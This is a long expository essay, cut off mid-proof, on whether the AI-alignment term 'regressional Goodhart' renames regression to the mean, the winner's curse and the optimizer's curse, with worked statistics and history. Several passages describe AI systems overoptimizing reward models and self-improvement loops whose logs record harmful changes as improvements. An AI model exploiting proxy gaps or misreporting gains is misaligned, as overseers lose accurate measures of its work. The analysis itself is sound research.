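# Regressional Goodhart, regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse: whether AI alignment renamed an old effect

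## Proxies, noise and selection

Regressional Goodhart is a term from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It means that when someone picks the top option on an imperfect score, its real value tends to be lower than the score suggests. The option usually came top partly on merit and partly because the score erred in its favour. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

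Statisticians, animal breeders, auction theorists and decision analysts described and named effects of this kind before alignment researchers did. Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases with an extreme score on one measure to be less extreme on a related one. The winner's curse is the disappointment of a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize, and the optimizer's curse is the same disappointment for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Is regressional Goodhart the same effect under a new name, and did the people who adopted that name know about the old ones?

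Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scores best. Within a few pages, they invoke the breeders' equation for selection, the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart. Whether these are three ideas or one is hard to judge without writing out the simplest version of the effect, which takes only a little algebra.

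### Hiring by test score

Suppose a company has one job and 100 applicants, and it hires whoever scores highest on a test. The company's goal is good work over the following years. It can't observe that when it hires, so it uses the test score as a proxy. The difference between the two is noise, such as lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, or a question that one applicant happened to practise the week before. Selection is choosing the top scorer from the 100 applicants.

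Even when a test is fair, in the sense that its noise averages zero for every applicant, the top score tends to overstate the winner's ability. The bias comes from choosing the highest score, which selects for luck as well as ability. If the company gave the winner a second test of the same kind, the score would probably be lower, because the winner's ability would be the same but they would be unlikely to be as lucky again.

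### The same choice with a language model

Developers of language models also make this kind of choice, but among many more candidates. They want responses that people would judge to be good, but asking people about every response costs too much. So they collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and says which is better, and train a second model to predict those judgments. This reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is the proxy.

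In experiments the goal is often a number as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The large model's score, called the gold reward, served as the goal, so they could measure it for any response, which would be too expensive with human judges.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top scorer. This is the same kind of selection as in the hiring example. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n as a search for the reward model's maximum. That description fits, since with n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores nearly half the time. Even if a reward model is accurate on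 ordinary responses, a fault among the highest scores can therefore determine which response the user sees.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This still favors whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates, even though the process doesn't select from a set of n candidates.

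Both methods move the output away from what the starting model would have written. Researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response from the optimized model and ask how many times likelier the optimized model was to write it than the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

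Here $\pi$ is the optimized model and $\pi_0$ is the starting one, and the divergence is zero if they are identical. Developers often subtract β times the divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase the reward.

For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Gao and colleagues treat this value as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close when the model is very unlikely to give the same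 response twice. Comparing methods by their KL divergence is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a similar result to best-of-n only at a far larger divergence, and they warn against using it to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

### The normal model

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates regressional Goodhart with M = G + Z, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and Z is normally distributed noise. If we also assume that G is normal and independent of Z, there is an exact formula for how good the company should expect an applicant with a score of m to be.

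Because G and Z are independent, their variances add, so Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(Z). The covariance of G with M is just Var(G), since the noise contributes nothing to it. Now define

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This is the reliability ratio, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the goal. Use it as the slope for predicting G from M, and call whatever the prediction misses R:

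$$R = (G - \mathbb{E}[G]) - r\,(M - \mathbb{E}[M])$$

The covariance of R with M is Var(G) − r Var(M), which is zero by the definition of r. R and M are jointly normal, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore tells the company nothing about R, which averages zero at every value of m, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + r\,(m - \mathbb{E}[M])$$

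We should expect a fraction r of the applicant's lead over the average score to be real. When r = 1 there is no noise, and when r is near 0 the differences in score are almost all noise. When r = 1/2, the goal and the noise vary around their averages in exactly the same way, so by symmetry we should expect each to account for half of the lead.

Gao and colleagues prove this formula in an appendix, where they call it the regressional Goodhart identity. They also show that it holds approximately even if the noise Z is not normal, as long as Z stays within a narrow enough band around its mean.

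Reliability ratios can be very low in practice. Hu and Tang had Qwen models propose rewrites of their own instructions, then scored the rewrites on one set of questions and checked them on another. When the first set had 16 questions, the top-scoring rewrite's real lead over the average rewrite was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

### The best of 100

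Suppose, for example, that the goal and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has variance 2, a standard deviation of about 1.41, and a reliability ratio of 1/2. The company tests 100 applicants and picks the one with the top score.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, according to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Proxy scores are 1.41 times as spread out, so the winning score averages about 3.55. The formula above, for an applicant with score m, also applies to a winner with score m. The applicants are independent, so the 99 losing scores carry no information about how the winner's score splits between ability and luck. On average, half of the winning score is ability, so the winner's goal value averages 1.77. If the company could have seen the goal and chosen by it, that average would have been 2.51.

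These figures show two different gaps. The company read a score of 3.55 and got a goal value of 1.77. The difference, also 1.77, is the overestimate, and it equals the goal value only because r is 1/2. A noiseless test would have got the company 2.51. The difference between that and the 1.77 it got is the shortfall, which is 0.73 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Gao and colleagues use "shortfall" for the gap between predicted and actual reward, which is called the overestimate here.

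A company that knows r can correct the overestimate by halving the winner's lead. The resulting estimate, 1.77, is right on average. But the correction doesn't change who gets the job, so the shortfall is still 0.73.

Unlike the shortfall, the overestimate also depends on the proxy's units. Marks out of 100, for example, have to be converted into units of job performance before they can overestimate it. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues point out, so changing the scale while preserving the order changes the apparent overestimate but not the choice. This matters in practice for reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale their scores before they could compare proxy with gold, but this didn't affect which response best-of-n picked.

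More noise makes both gaps worse, at very different rates. Write κ for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and σ for the standard deviation of the goal. The overestimate is κσ(1 − r)/√r and the shortfall is κσ(1 − √r). For the best of 100, with the goal's variance still 1:

| Noise variance | Reliability ratio | Winner's proxy score | Winner's goal value | Overestimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
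| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 1.39 |

The overestimate can grow without limit, but the shortfall can't exceed 2.51, because a company with a useless test hires at random and gets an average applicant.

In the middle row, half of the variation in scores is luck, but the company still gets 71 percent of the gain that a perfect test would have given it, because when it misses the best applicant it usually hires another good one. It probably does miss the best applicant. In the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, two measures need a correlation of about 0.91 for the same person out of 100 to have an even chance of ranking first on both, and the correlation between goal and proxy here is √r, or 0.71.

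In this model, harder selection makes the winning score more misleading but also makes the hire better. The winner's goal value and the overestimate both average 1.09 with 10 applicants and 1.77 with 100. Gui and colleagues prove that the expected goal value of the best-of-n choice never falls as n grows, even if the goal isn't normal, provided its values are bounded and the noise is normal and independent of it. The model can't produce overoptimization, where more pressure on the proxy lowers the gold reward.

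Independent normal draws may have quite a lot to do with language models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on the labels, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The maximum of n normal draws grows with n at the same slow rate when n is large. Their theory treats the task as picking among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons, and its curve explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks. A plain logarithm did about as well for their smallest reward model, so the results support slow growth of this general kind more firmly than they support the exact curve.

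### The four Goodhart categories

Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy lists four ways a proxy can fail, of which noise is only one. In regressional Goodhart, choosing by an imperfect proxy selects for the difference between proxy and goal as well as for the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into an unusual region where the familiar relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as it might for an applicant who scores far above anyone whose job performance the test's designers had checked. In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy intervenes to raise it and so breaks its connection with the goal, as when a firm coaches its staff in test technique and expects better work. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the fact that the proxy decides the outcome, as when an applicant buys the answers.

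The definition of regressional Goodhart is loose enough to cover both the overestimate and the shortfall. Manheim and Garrabrant's further claim about their model, that G will be predictably smaller than M when M is large, concerns only the overestimate. Hu and Tang later drew the distinction differently. They call their formula for the overestimate the optimizer's curse and use "regressional Goodhart" for a case in which every proposed rewrite is equally harmful. The candidates' scores then differ only by luck, so the reliability ratio is zero. If the system tests each round on fresh questions and accepts any rewrite that appears to beat its current instructions, its real performance drifts downward while the log records every accepted change as an improvement.

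## How the name regressional Goodhart arose, 2014 to 2018

Regressional Goodhart got its name in a run of blog posts, most of them on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who work on AI alignment publish. Their writers freely used at least some of the older terms for the effect, but nearly all of those terms disappeared when the posts became a paper.

### Lewis on tall basketball players

Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, posted *Why the tails come apart* on August 1, 2014. Lewis had noticed that the most extreme people on a predictor are rarely the most extreme on the thing it predicts. NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best of their time.

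One possible reason is that more isn't always better. Very tall players might be less agile. Lewis thought such trade-offs were common but doubted that they explained every case. The more general explanation is statistical. If two variables are correlated, but not perfectly, their scatter plot looks like a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner, so its highest and rightmost points are in different places.

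Lewis also gave a toy model in which wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the 500 will usually be much more conscientious than the most conscientious of the 10. In standard deviations, the two traits add up to an average of about 6.0 for the richest of the 500 and about 5.5 for the richest of the 10, so the richest person is probably not one of the most intelligent.

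This is the hiring model in different units. The two look different because the proxy in the hiring model is the goal plus noise, while here the goal (wealth) is the proxy (intelligence) plus conscientiousness. But doubling everyone's intelligence score and subtracting their wealth leaves intelligence minus conscientiousness, which is independent of wealth. The doubled score is therefore wealth plus independent noise, with a reliability ratio of 1/2.

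Changing the units changes the overestimate. On Lewis's scale, a person with an intelligence of 4 has an expected wealth of 4, so the score doesn't overestimate wealth. Doubling the scale raises that person's score to 8 but leaves their expected wealth at 4, so the score is now 4 too high. The shortfall stays the same, because doubling every score doesn't change who comes first. Lewis's post is mostly about the shortfall, though later writers also cited it for the overestimate.

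Lewis mentioned two older ideas that the scatter plot can illustrate. It shows the winner's curse if its axes are the estimated and actual size of an effect, and regression to the mean if they are performance now and performance later. Lewis cited no research on either, and credited an essay by Grady Towers for the graphical explanation. Lewis opened the post with a worry that it "rehashes things" everyone already knows.

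It also contains a slip that suggests Lewis was working things out from scratch. Lewis wrote that if a predictor has an R-squared of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on it should be only two above average on the outcome. That would be right for a correlation of 0.5, but R-squared is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 2.8.

The practical advice was sound, at least for the toy model. Lewis was writing partly for effective altruists, who try to find the charities that do the most good. The charity they rate highest probably isn't the best one, but they don't know which one is better. It is therefore still their best bet, though they should be less confident in it.

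### Yudkowsky adds Goodhart

Lewis didn't mention Goodhart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Goodhart's name in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He coined the phrase for a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. If people give a powerful AI a proxy U for their real values V, the AI "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V", even if it isn't trying to exploit the difference.

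The article builds openly on the older work. Yudkowsky starts with the winner's curse, using an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder, then moves on to the optimizer's curse.

In Yudkowsky's example of the optimizer's curse, five actions are really worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normal, the highest estimate belongs to a losing action about 90 percent of the time. In the hiring example, the top scorer was still the best choice because every applicant's score was equally noisy. That no longer holds here, because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to come out very high.

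Yudkowsky also described the Bayesian correction that James Smith and Robert Winkler, both decision analysts, proposed when they named the optimizer's curse in 2006. The decision-maker starts with a prior, which is a set of assumptions about how good the options usually are, and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. Yudkowsky objected that this works only if the prior and the assumed amounts of noise are right. If they are badly wrong for some options, a search over enough options will tend to find one of those.

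Yudkowsky's article now covered the older literature, its solution and a reason to doubt that solution, but it didn't establish when Goodhart's curse applies. Yudkowsky admits that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions, and credits Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, with an awkward case. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, the goal still regresses towards its mean, but choosing the highest proxy value is the best available strategy and will probably get a very good result.

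### Three levels and then four categories

Garrabrant split the curse up in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. This post was almost certainly published by October 2017, since posts and comments from that month link to it, although the forum dates it December 30, 2017, three minutes after the taxonomy that replaced it. Yudkowsky's article must be earlier, because Garrabrant quotes it in the post.

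Garrabrant called the first level "regressing to the mean". The example uses the same normal model as the example above of the best of 100 applicants. Garrabrant pointed out the overestimate, then separately described the shortfall for the best of a million points.

At the second level, selection destroys the correlation. Suppose the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1000, and the goal equals the proxy, except that the goal is 0 when the proxy is 1000. The two are almost perfectly correlated because only one of the 1001 points is an exception. But someone who picks the highest proxy value gets a goal of 0, the worst possible value. At the third level, another agent exploits the proxy. For example, a company that rewards programmers for lines of code gives them a reason to write a script that generates useless lines.

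The post begins by listing related ideas, including the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse, regression to the mean, overfitting and Lewis's tails, so Garrabrant was clearly treating the first level as already known. His new contribution was to separate this mild effect from the two that can ruin the outcome.

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, dated December 30, 2017, turned the first level into regressional Goodhart, the second into extremal Goodhart and the third into adversarial Goodhart. Garrabrant added causal Goodhart as a fourth category.

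Garrabrant named the older terms again and linked to Smith and Winkler's paper. But he now treated regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the tail effect Lewis described as examples of regressional Goodhart, which made the newest term the general one. Regression to the mean is an odd fit, because it can happen without anyone choosing anything. The sons of very tall men are on average closer to ordinary height than their fathers, even though nobody picked the fathers for their height.

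### What Garrabrant advised

Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four categories and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal aren't exactly the same.

Garrabrant advises that if you only want to choose well, and noise is the only problem, you should still take the option with the highest proxy value. Its score will be an overestimate, but it will be better in expectation than options with lower scores. If you can choose the proxy too, he recommends one that is more closely correlated with the goal. In the hiring example, this correctly leads to hiring the top scorer and looking for a better test. But the advice fails for Yudkowsky's ten actions, where following the highest estimate usually loses $20. Garrabrant didn't state the assumption his advice needs, which is that the estimates are about equally noisy, or at least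 that a higher score always means a higher expected goal value.

Garrabrant suggested two corrections for people who also want to know how good their choice is. One is to calculate the expected goal value given the winning proxy score, which requires knowing how the proxy and the goal are related. The other is to find a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors, then use the first to choose an option and the second to estimate its value.

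The second correction is easier to use, because you don't need to know the reliability ratio. Suppose the company gives the best of its 100 applicants another test. The second score will average 1.77, the same as the winner's average ability, so the company can use it without adjustment. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they hold back some of their data for a final test. The correction stops working if the company retests ten applicants and hires whoever scores highest the second time, because then it is selecting for luck on the second test too.

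### Goodhart's original statement

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, attribute the better-known wording, about measures that become targets, to Strathern in 1997. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects to attributing that wording to Goodhart, and argues that an economist in his job could hardly have opposed targets in general.

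The original wording fits regressional Goodhart badly because no regularity collapses in the normal model. The formula for an applicant's expected ability, given their score, is exactly as accurate for the top scorer as for everyone else. The company is disappointed only if it treated the score itself as the applicant's ability.

Yudkowsky's example of Goodhart's law is closer to what Goodhart described. In it, a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3 percent, measured in a particular way. Accountants then adjust the balance sheets to raise the measured figure, which becomes a much worse guide to whether a bank is stable. The relation between the measure and the goal changes because people respond to the rule.

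Garrabrant agreed that the original law was mainly about the adversarial kind. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* calls the adversarial level "the thing most behind the original Goodhart's Law", with some contribution from the second level. The taxonomy post also identifies adversarial Goodhart as the primary mechanism. Neither post connects the regressional kind to the original law. Of the four categories, it has the weakest claim to Goodhart's name, and it is also the one that already had several names.

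### The 2018 paper

Manheim and Garrabrant released the first version of their paper on March 13, 2018, and revised it three times, most recently on February 24, 2019. One of their aims was to clear up terminology. They write in the abstract that people misunderstand Goodhart failures partly because the terms for discussing them are ambiguous.

They kept the blog post's definition of regressional Goodhart, in which someone who selects on a proxy selects for the true goal, but "also for the difference between the proxy and the goal". Their simple model is again M = G plus normal noise. They add that the effect "cannot be avoided", a little stronger than Garrabrant's earlier "hardest to avoid". Whether this is true depends on which gap they mean, since the company in the hiring example could correct the overestimate but not the shortfall.

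The paper's additions mostly concern the other three categories. Manheim and Garrabrant divided extremal Goodhart in two. In model insufficiency, people have learned an approximation that works for ordinary cases but is too simple for extreme ones. In regime change, the extreme cases follow different rules. For causal Goodhart, they drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, which show how the effect of an intervention depends on where someone makes it. For example, acting on a shared cause of the metric and the goal has different results from acting on the metric alone.

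They also divided adversarial Goodhart, using names from older work. One is Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people corrupt the indicators used to make decisions about them. Another is the cobra effect, named after a story in which a bounty on cobras led people to breed them. In a comment on Abram Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Manheim later took the simpler view that adversaries produce the same three failures a single optimizer can produce alone, and add competition, conflict over resources and coordination problems.

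The paper does not divide regressional Goodhart into subcategories. Its section on the effect gives only one other name, "Tails come apart", citing Lewis. The section omits regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, all of which Garrabrant had listed less than three months before. It also omits the advice about what to do.

Manheim and Garrabrant cite seven sources, which are Goodhart's 1975 paper, Garrabrant's taxonomy post, an article comparing Campbell's law with Goodhart's, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Lewis's post, a paper by Campbell, and a book by Horst Siebert on the cobra effect. They looked up where the names Campbell's law and the cobra effect came from, so they had some interest in earlier work. But their oldest source on selection on noise is Lewis's blog post, which was then four years old, and Lewis wasn't sure it contained anything new.

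A reader could still find the older literature, because the paper's reference list includes Garrabrant's post, which links to Smith and Winkler. But someone who read only the paper would learn that regressional Goodhart is also called "Tails come apart", and would have no reason to look in a journal of decision analysis for a way to correct for the effect.

In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim wrote that most of the issues it raised weren't new but that the framing was useful, so it would be unfair to say he was claiming priority.

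### The optimizer's curse comes back

The older name reappeared in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the essay Manheim commented on, which came out on November 4, 2018. In it, Demski and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart is "more commonly known as the optimizer's curse" and is related to regression to the mean. The taxonomy post had treated the optimizer's curse as one example of regressional Goodhart, not as another name for it.

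Demski and Garrabrant also bring back the Bayesian correction. They note that it usually removes the disappointment without improving the choice, as in the hiring example.

They also give an exception, in which the goal is normally distributed with variance 1 and the proxy is the goal plus 10 or minus 10 with even odds. A proxy value of 9 then almost certainly means a goal value of −1, and a proxy value of −8 a goal value of 2. Anyone who knows this can undo the error and pick the best option overall, whereas choosing the highest proxy value finds only the best of the options that happened to get plus 10.

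The correction improves the result by only about a tenth. With 100 options, about 50 get plus 10, and the best of 50 normal draws averages 2.25, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. But the correction reduces the overestimate from 10 to almost nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, since one can "just use Bayes", but they add that this may not work. The calculation is often too hard, and it can be trusted only if the prior gives some weight to the way the world really is, a condition they call realizability. Yudkowsky made a similar objection about the prior, saying that the remedy needs one without serious flaws.

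Manheim and Garrabrant last revised their paper less than four months after this essay appeared, and still didn't cite Smith and Winkler.

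## The case that it is an old effect under a new name

Some writers on regressional Goodhart think it is one of several names for the same effect. In forum discussions, commenters have called it nearly identical to regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and Lewis's "tails come apart". One list also includes the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each take an action alone and the person who overrates it most goes ahead.

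We can check this by translating each older result from its own notation into the normal model. In that model the proxy M is the goal G plus independent noise Z, and we expect a fraction r of any lead in the proxy to be real. If the older results are all this formula or follow from it, the commenters are right, at least about the mathematics.

### Parents and children

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, who made up 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the same scale as the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get what he called the mid-parent height. On average, children deviated from the population mean of 68¼ inches by about two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so couples 3 inches above the mean had children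 about 2 inches above it.

In terms of regressional Goodhart, the mid-parent's height is the proxy, the part of it that parents pass on is the goal, and the rest is noise. Some of the noise would come from how the parents grew up and some from careless measurement, since Galton often didn't know whether people had taken their shoes off. His two-thirds is then the reliability ratio r.

Galton explained the pattern as dilution. Children inherit partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group, and he compared their influence to water poured into wine. But dilution can't explain why his own table also shows regression from children to parents, since parents don't inherit from their children. When he started from the children, the mid-parents deviated only one-third as much as the children did. Regression happens in both directions because neither height fully determines the other. The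 backward figure is half the forward one because a mid-parent height is the average of two people's heights, which has half the variance of one person's height.

He also worked out why regression doesn't gradually make everyone the same height:

$$v^2\,\frac{p^2}{2} + f^2 = p^2$$

Here p is the spread of heights in the population, 1.7 inches, v is the regression ratio, two-thirds, and f is the spread among children whose mid-parents were equally tall, 1.5 inches. Averaging two parents' heights halves the variance, and regression shrinks it further, to about 0.64. The variance among children of equally tall mid-parents adds 2.25, which brings the total back to 2.89, the square of 1.7.

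Galton then removed every mention of heredity from the problem and gave it to J. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician. Dickson derived the patterns in the table from three numbers and the assumption that the deviations were normal. So by 1886 regression to the mean was already a general result about correlated normal variables.

Both of Lewis's arguments from 2014 are in Galton too. Galton drew lines through equal entries in his table and got tilted ellipses. He noted that the horizontal and vertical tangents touch these ellipses at different points, which is why the highest point in Lewis's scatter plot isn't the rightmost one. Galton also wrote that the ablest child of one gifted couple will probably be less gifted than the ablest among the children of very many mediocre couples. Lewis used the same argument about group size to explain why the richest person is probably not one of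 the most intelligent.

### Test scores and fleeces

In the 1920s the American psychologist Truman Kelley gave the formula for a single test-taker. Test theory splits an observed score X into a true score T, which is the average the person would get over many equivalent tests, and an error. The test's reliability ρ is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Kelley's estimate of the true score is

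$$\hat{T} = \rho X + (1 - \rho)\bar{X}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the group's average score. For someone who scores 130 on a test with an average of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 124. If we subtract $\bar{X}$ from both sides, we get the normal model's formula with different letters.

Test theory also offers a way to find ρ without knowing anyone's true score. If two versions of a test have independent errors of the same size, their results have only the true score in common, so the correlation between them equals ρ. If the company in the hiring example gave its applicants two versions of its test, the correlation should be about 0.5.

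This translation is imperfect because a true score isn't quite the same as the goal. An applicant might do well on every version of the test because that style of question suits them. In test theory that advantage is part of the true score, but for the company it is noise. Kelley's formula corrects only for luck that would change from one test to the next. Psychologists treat the applicant's lasting advantage separately, as a question of validity.

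A breeder who breeds only from the woolliest sheep can predict how woolly their lambs will be, on average, with the breeder's equation, R = h²S, for which Hu and Tang cite a 1937 work by the American animal geneticist Jay Lush. S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the flock's. R, the response, is how far their offspring's average is above the flock's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. If a flock averages 4 kilograms of wool, the chosen sheep average 5 and the heritability is 0.4, the lambs should average about 4.4 kilograms once grown.

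Galton had already run an experiment of this kind on sweet peas. He sent friends seeds of seven sizes to plant and measured the seeds that the plants produced. The largest parent seeds, 0.21 inches across, had offspring averaging 0.175 inches, while the smallest, 0.15 inches across, had offspring averaging 0.153 inches. The difference between these offspring averages was 0.022 inches, a little over a third of the 0.06-inch difference between the parents.

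The heritability plays the part of r, so the breeder's equation is the normal model's formula averaged over the selected animals. It also gives the overestimate, which is whatever part of S doesn't show up in R. Hu and Tang do this subtraction in their model. If candidates have independent errors, the best-scoring one leads the average by κσ_M, where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and σ_M is the standard deviation of the proxy. Then

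$$S - R = (1 - r)\,\kappa\,\sigma_M$$

Hu and Tang call this gap the optimizer's curse and also describe it as the selected candidate's regression to the mean. In the hiring example, S is 3.55 and R is 1.77.

Selecting on the proxy achieves only a fraction √r of the gain from selecting on the goal itself. Breeders also have a term for this fraction, the accuracy of selection. In the hiring example it is 0.71.

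### Oil leases

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. In 1971 they wrote about auctions in which companies submit sealed bids for the right to drill on a tract of land. The oil is worth roughly the same to every company, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company bids based on its own estimate. The engineers concluded that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", even if the companies' estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) confirmed this hypothesis with a mathematical model and extended it to more general conditions.

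Some of their evidence came from the Gulf of Mexico. Land there was much cheaper before 1950, but since then the industry had earned less than a local credit union would have paid it. They also cited a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77 percent of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26 percent. As Thaler points out, these figures are consistent with the winner's curse but don't prove that anyone bid irrationally.

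Later studies of the Gulf leases disagreed about whether the companies lost money. Thaler reports that Walter Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau used different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and found that the companies profited. But they also found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids. Texaco would have maximized its profit by bidding 15 percent of what it did.

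Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder one, the winner overestimates the tract's value and is disappointed, but can still make a profit.

In the normal model, each company's estimate is the value of the tract plus its own noise. The value is the same for every company, so their estimates differ only because of noise, and r is zero within a single auction. The highest estimate is therefore too high, on average, by κ standard deviations of the noise, which is about 1.03 for a company that beats three others and 2.26 for one that beats 50. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel ill.

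*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports that the winner's curse gets worse with more bidders and with more uncertainty. In 48 auctions, business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the auctions went to people who overestimated the value, and the winning bids averaged $10.01.

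Tracts differ in value, so across many auctions r is above zero and a high bid contains some information about the oil. Lohrenz and Oden (1973), in *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases*, found that leases with the most and highest bids tended to produce more revenue, but less for each dollar the winner paid up front. We would expect both results under the normal model, since the goal rises with the proxy but more slowly.

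### Disappointment without rivals

The effect can also occur without an auction. In 1974 K. C. Brown explained why a company's forecasts for its investment projects can look too optimistic even if its forecasters have no such bias. The company goes ahead only with projects whose forecasts are high enough, so it never finds out which of the low forecasts were too low.

Brown's company accepts any project that clears a hurdle, rather than only the best one, so the effect can appear even when there is only one option. Hu and Tang give an example in which a proposed change is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. The measurement is right on average, but about one time in six it makes the change appear to help. If someone accepts the change only in those cases, the measurements they act on are too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

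In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision-maker gets and what they had estimated. A decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best should expect to be disappointed on average.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, treat postdecision surprise, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in auctions as one failure. They cite Harrison and March for the point that this failure is an instance of regression to the mean, so the connection is probably at least 40 years old. They study an algorithm that assigns treatments to people using a model's predictions of how each person would respond. Even if the predictions are good, the algorithm tends to pick treatments whose benefits the model has overestimated. This is very close to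 Manheim and Garrabrant's description of regressional Goodhart, but Bastani and colleagues call it the winner's curse.

### Smith and Winkler's theorem

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) contains the most general of these results. A decision-maker has n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and an estimate Vᵢ of each μᵢ. An option's true value is what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A company might pay consultants $50,000 for the estimates when finding the true values would cost millions.

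The theorem assumes that every estimate is unbiased given the true values:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_i \mid \mu_1, \dots, \mu_n] = \mu_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Let i* be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*} - V_{i^*}] \le 0$$

In other words, the chosen option is worth no more on average than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let j be the option that is truly the best. Then

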